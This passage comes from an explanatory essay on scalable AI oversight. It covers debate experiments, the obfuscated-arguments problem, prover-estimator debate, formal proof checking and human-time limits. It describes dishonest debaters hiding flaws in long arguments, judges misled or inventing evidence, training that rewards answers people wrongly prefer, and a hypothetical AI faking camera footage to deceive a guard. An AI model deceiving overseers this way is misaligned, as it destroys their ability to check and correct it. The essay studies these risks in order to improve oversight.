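The judge may have picked up the bound from the leaked reasoning, in which case the debate helped by accident. The example still shows that a short calculation can be enough to reject a long program, but also that it reveals little about the rest of the program. Neither the critic nor the judge noticed that, for n = 3 and s = 6, the same program also makes vertex 3 its own parent. If someone had corrected only the lower bound, a judge who tested only small sums would have accepted a program that was still broken.

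The second problem is to find how many points of a grid one must block to close off a disc of radius n, so that no path of horizontal and vertical steps leads out of it. The proposer's program rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies by four. According to the researchers, the program prints 4 for n = 0, where the answer should be 1, and when the critic raised this case, the judge dismissed it by inventing a line of code that handled zero. In the transcript, however, the program contains that line and prints 1. The judge was right to dismiss this objection and the critic's other one, that the program simply prints 4n, because both were false.

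The judge was still wrong to accept the program, which prints 16 for n = 4 when the correct answer is 20. The judge did test a larger case, n = 10, for which the program prints 64 and the correct answer is 56. But the judge took its expected answer from the proposer's own formula, which also gives 64, so the comparison could not have failed.

These corrections don't affect the measured gains, which come from comparing verdicts with an answer key, but they make the second condition less certain. A single language model read the transcripts to estimate how often judges did their own checking, and no human has tested how reliable its readings are. The researchers also used those readings when they wrote up the examples.

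A third example, from the puzzles, fits their argument better. The rule turned a small grid into a larger fractal-like pattern. The proposer's answer had 165 wrong cells out of 400, but neither the critic nor the judge could work out the rule. The critic noticed that one corner of the answer was a copy of the original grid, decided that this might be legitimate, and agreed with the proposer. The judge reconsidered the copy and found that the answer broke a pattern in the worked examples. The original grid appeared only once in each example but twice in the answer, so the judge rejected the answer with 70 per cent confidence.

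Elasky and colleagues' judges had concepts suited to the tasks. They could read code and compare grids, but were less able than the debaters. The judges in the New York University pilots could not program, so those pilots would have tested a wider gap if the models had argued well enough.

### When the critic can't find the error

An honest critic may know that an argument's conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after experiments in which people debated tricky physics questions before judges who couldn't answer them unaided. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of steps that each looked plausible, and the honest debater could not say which step was wrong.

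Suppose, for example, that a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes that nobody knows. A debater claims that the number is itself prime. He divides the possible smaller factors into a million ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false. The honest debater can show by a quick test that the number is not prime, so she knows that one assertion must be false. But to identify it, she would have to find roughly where the smaller prime lies, and no known method could do that in a reasonable time. A judge who checks a few ranges at random will almost certainly pick true assertions.

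Here the honest debater could win by showing the judge the quick test. On other questions she may have no quick test, and may know the conclusion is wrong only from her general understanding.

If the judge rejects every long argument that the critic calls obfuscated, a dishonest critic would make the same complaint about sound ones. If the judge instead accepts any argument in which the critic can't find a specific mistake, a dishonest debater wins by making mistakes hard to find. Training would reward debaters for learning to do this, whether or not they knew where the mistake was.

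Elasky and colleagues think this concern doesn't apply directly to their set-up, because the theoretical analysis assumes a different form of debate and particular differences in computing power. But their experiments don't rule out the problem arising in training, since nobody had trained the models to win debates.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras change the critic's task. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to name a false one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it is reduced to one small enough for a person to judge.

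Suppose that an argument has 100 steps, that all of them must hold, and that one is false but neither side knows which. The estimator can give each step a probability of 99 per cent. If it treats the steps as independent, the probability that they all hold is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the prover has not established its conclusion. To do better, it has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. Imagine that it picks a step at random, argues that 99 per cent is too low, and earns the difference between the estimate and the truth. It will gain one point 99 times out of 100 and lose 99 points the other time, which averages out to nothing. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can no longer profit from hiding it.

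But the same arithmetic can also give an honest argument a low probability. If all 100 steps are true but the estimator can't confirm them, it may again give each one 99 per cent, which puts the sound conclusion at 37 per cent. The prover can correct one estimate, but that barely changes the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments, where small errors in the estimates for the steps have little effect on the estimate for the conclusion. An argument supported by several separate lines of evidence might qualify, but a long one that fails if any step fails usually won't.

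The guarantee also assumes that the honest prover can find a stable argument for the right answer. Nobody has shown that such arguments exist for most of the questions an overseer would care about. A person also still has to judge the last, smallest claims correctly. If one of those claims uses concepts she lacks, dividing the argument into smaller parts has not removed the difficulty of judging it.

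### Proofs that nobody has to read

Mathematics is the best case for checking work without understanding it, but only if someone checks the proof itself. Elasky and colleagues left ordinary mathematics problems out of their main experiments because a model could reach the right number by bad reasoning. In one pilot debate, the critic approved a correct final answer and an unproved step that the answer depended on. They then collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models could hardly have memorised, and still found correct answers with nonsensical steps. So a judge who finds a mistake in such a solution can't conclude that the answer is wrong.

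A proof assistant, such as Lean, avoids this by requiring every step to be written in a formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to follow the proof or trust whoever wrote it. This holds even if the proof runs to thousands of pages or uses concepts no mathematician has thought of, as long as it defines them in terms the kernel accepts. An overseer can therefore rely on a superhuman abstraction in such a proof without learning it.

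Developers already use formal proof checking for work produced by AI. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaProof had written Lean proofs for three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. When a model offers a result without a formal proof, mathematicians still have to read the argument.

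Even with a formal proof, someone has to understand what the theorem states, because the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement means what the reader thinks it means. In Lean, for example, ordinary subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so that 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that

a − b ≥ 0

for all natural numbers a and b. The proof is valid, but a reader who takes the minus sign in its usual sense will come away believing something false. A mistaken definition can do more damage. If a theorem applies to every object with a certain property, and an error in the definition means that no object could have that property, the theorem is trivially true and says nothing.

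A person can understand the statements of some theorems after a few minutes of explanation, but others take years of study. If a model produced a formal proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous unsolved problem in geometry, only specialists could tell whether the formal statement defined its objects correctly, though this would take them far less time than checking the proof. If a theorem were about a concept the model had invented, a reader could trace the definition back to familiar terms and still not know what the concept is useful for or why the theorem matters.

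The same difficulty arises in ordinary software, because even when running the tests requires no judgement, someone must judge what the program is supposed to do. One task in BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, calls for a series of dates that includes both the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, that means ten dates, but the official test accepted only nine. Elasky and colleagues, using language models for most of their review, flagged problems such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tests in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. In an earlier experiment on this collection, judges who saw a debate had accepted 90 per cent of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30 per cent for judges who saw only the answer. The researchers attributed this largely to such faults.

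Most of what an overseer wants to know has no agreed formal statement. The guard of ARC's imaginary vault could ask for a proof that the camera will show a diamond tomorrow, because a pattern of pixels is easy to define. But proving that the diamond will be there would require a formal definition of "diamond" in terms of whatever the AI represents, and nobody has one.

### Parts that remain matters of judgement

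In research, even many of the small questions are hard to settle. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research on making later AI systems safe.

They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though they can't state exactly what makes it one. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people consistently misjudge. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after decisive experiments and a new theory.

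Debate and related methods are supposed to break a hard question into parts that a person can judge. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will remain fuzzy. Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive people, then find a method that detects its deception. To decide whether a much larger model is safe, someone must judge how relevant that experiment is. The question is short and uses familiar words, but two experts who have read everything about the experiment may answer it differently, and no debater can settle it by pointing to a line of code or a number in a table.

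They accept that dividing a question is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

Combining the parts creates another difficulty. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that they all fail together is about 10 per cent. An overseer could check every paper competently and still be far too confident that the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one model write the papers, because the copies share their training and therefore many of their mistakes. They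 think no existing form of debate handles the problem satisfactorily.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), an earlier proposal from the same institute by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving, outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use inside the company. The argument relies on training the agent through debate so that honesty becomes its best strategy. This explicitly depends on people giving good enough answers to the questions at which the debates end. If their errors are systematic, training will teach the agent to give the answers people wrongly prefer.

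One reply is that human judgement doesn't have to be perfect, because random mistakes by many judges may largely cancel out, and developers can select and train judges or have them discuss hard cases. Bowkis and colleagues recommend some of these measures but expect them to be insufficient for the hardest tasks. If a whole profession shares a mistaken belief, averaging more of its members' opinions only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

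### A matter of degree or of kind

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people worry too much about work nobody could ever understand. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he argues that the more central difficulty is limited human time. People could understand any one of an AI system's actions if they investigated it for long enough, but there are too many actions to investigate them all. On this view, debate and similar methods are meant to give better oversight for the same amount of human time.

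Suppose a company's coding agents propose 10,000 changes a year and its engineers have 5,000 hours to review them, or half an hour per change. If an engineer needs 40 hours to be sure that a change contains no hidden weakness, the team can check only 125 changes that thoroughly. A critic who reliably pointed to the suspicious lines might reduce the 40 hours to half an hour. The engineers could then review every change, even though they could have understood any single change without the critic's help.

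Shlegeris also argues that much of the danger comes from the first very powerful systems, which may not be much cleverer than people. He finds it implausible that a developer would miss a dangerous action by one of these systems if it spent its entire budget examining that action. With the time it can spare for each action, the developer might well miss one. If he is right, researchers should study how oversight quality changes with effort, and whether powerful models could learn from a few very careful judgements instead of many quick ones.

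He concedes that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions. If checking one action would take more resources than the whole project, it makes no practical difference whether people could understand that action in principle.

Some theoretical work on debate fits his picture closely. A commenter on the post cites a 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate as the purest quantitative case, but says that obfuscated arguments "add back non-quantitative aspects". In the purest case, a person with enough time could follow the whole of an honest argument. Debate saves her the effort by directing her to the one step in dispute, but the honest debater can't direct her there when the argument is obfuscated.

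The opposing view is that more time cannot make up for a missing concept. The guard of the vault could watch the faked video a thousand times and still not know whether the diamond was safe, because the video looks the same as it would if the diamond were there. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar possibility for research. A sound argument that a very advanced system is safe might depend on concepts foreign to people, or on patterns the system has learned from far more data than anyone could examine. Reviewers could then read every line and still be unable to spot a mistake.

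However, overseers can put effort into learning as well as looking. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves solved more puzzles after an hour of examples. If a concept can be taught, Shlegeris's argument still applies, because learning it is another form of effort, though it may take a few overseers months of study instead of minutes for each action. The argument fails if nobody can teach the concept, or if overseers can't tell whether they have been taught the right one.

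Even then, a judge might not need the concept if its consequences show up in terms they understand. If a critic had told the owner of the mirror-image dog to ask whether it could digest its food, he could have tested this with a bowl of dog food, without knowing any chemistry. Suggesting such a question is probably the most valuable thing a critic can do for a judge who lacks a concept, since the judge's main difficulty is not knowing what to ask. But the critic needs a consequence that the judge can observe before the harm is done. In the vault, a critic could tell the guard that the image is a fake and suggest that he open the door and look. If he can't open the door, and the AI has prepared every instrument he might consult, he has no independent way to check which debater is right.

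Researchers could get some evidence about which kind of gap they face by giving judges more and more time with a problem. If accuracy keeps rising, the obstacle is largely a lack of time. If it stays flat while specialists with the same material do much better, the judges lack expertise, and training should help. If the specialists' accuracy also stays flat, they may lack a concept they need. But the problem may just need more time than they were given, and in the cases that matter most, researchers would have no answer key to measure accuracy against.
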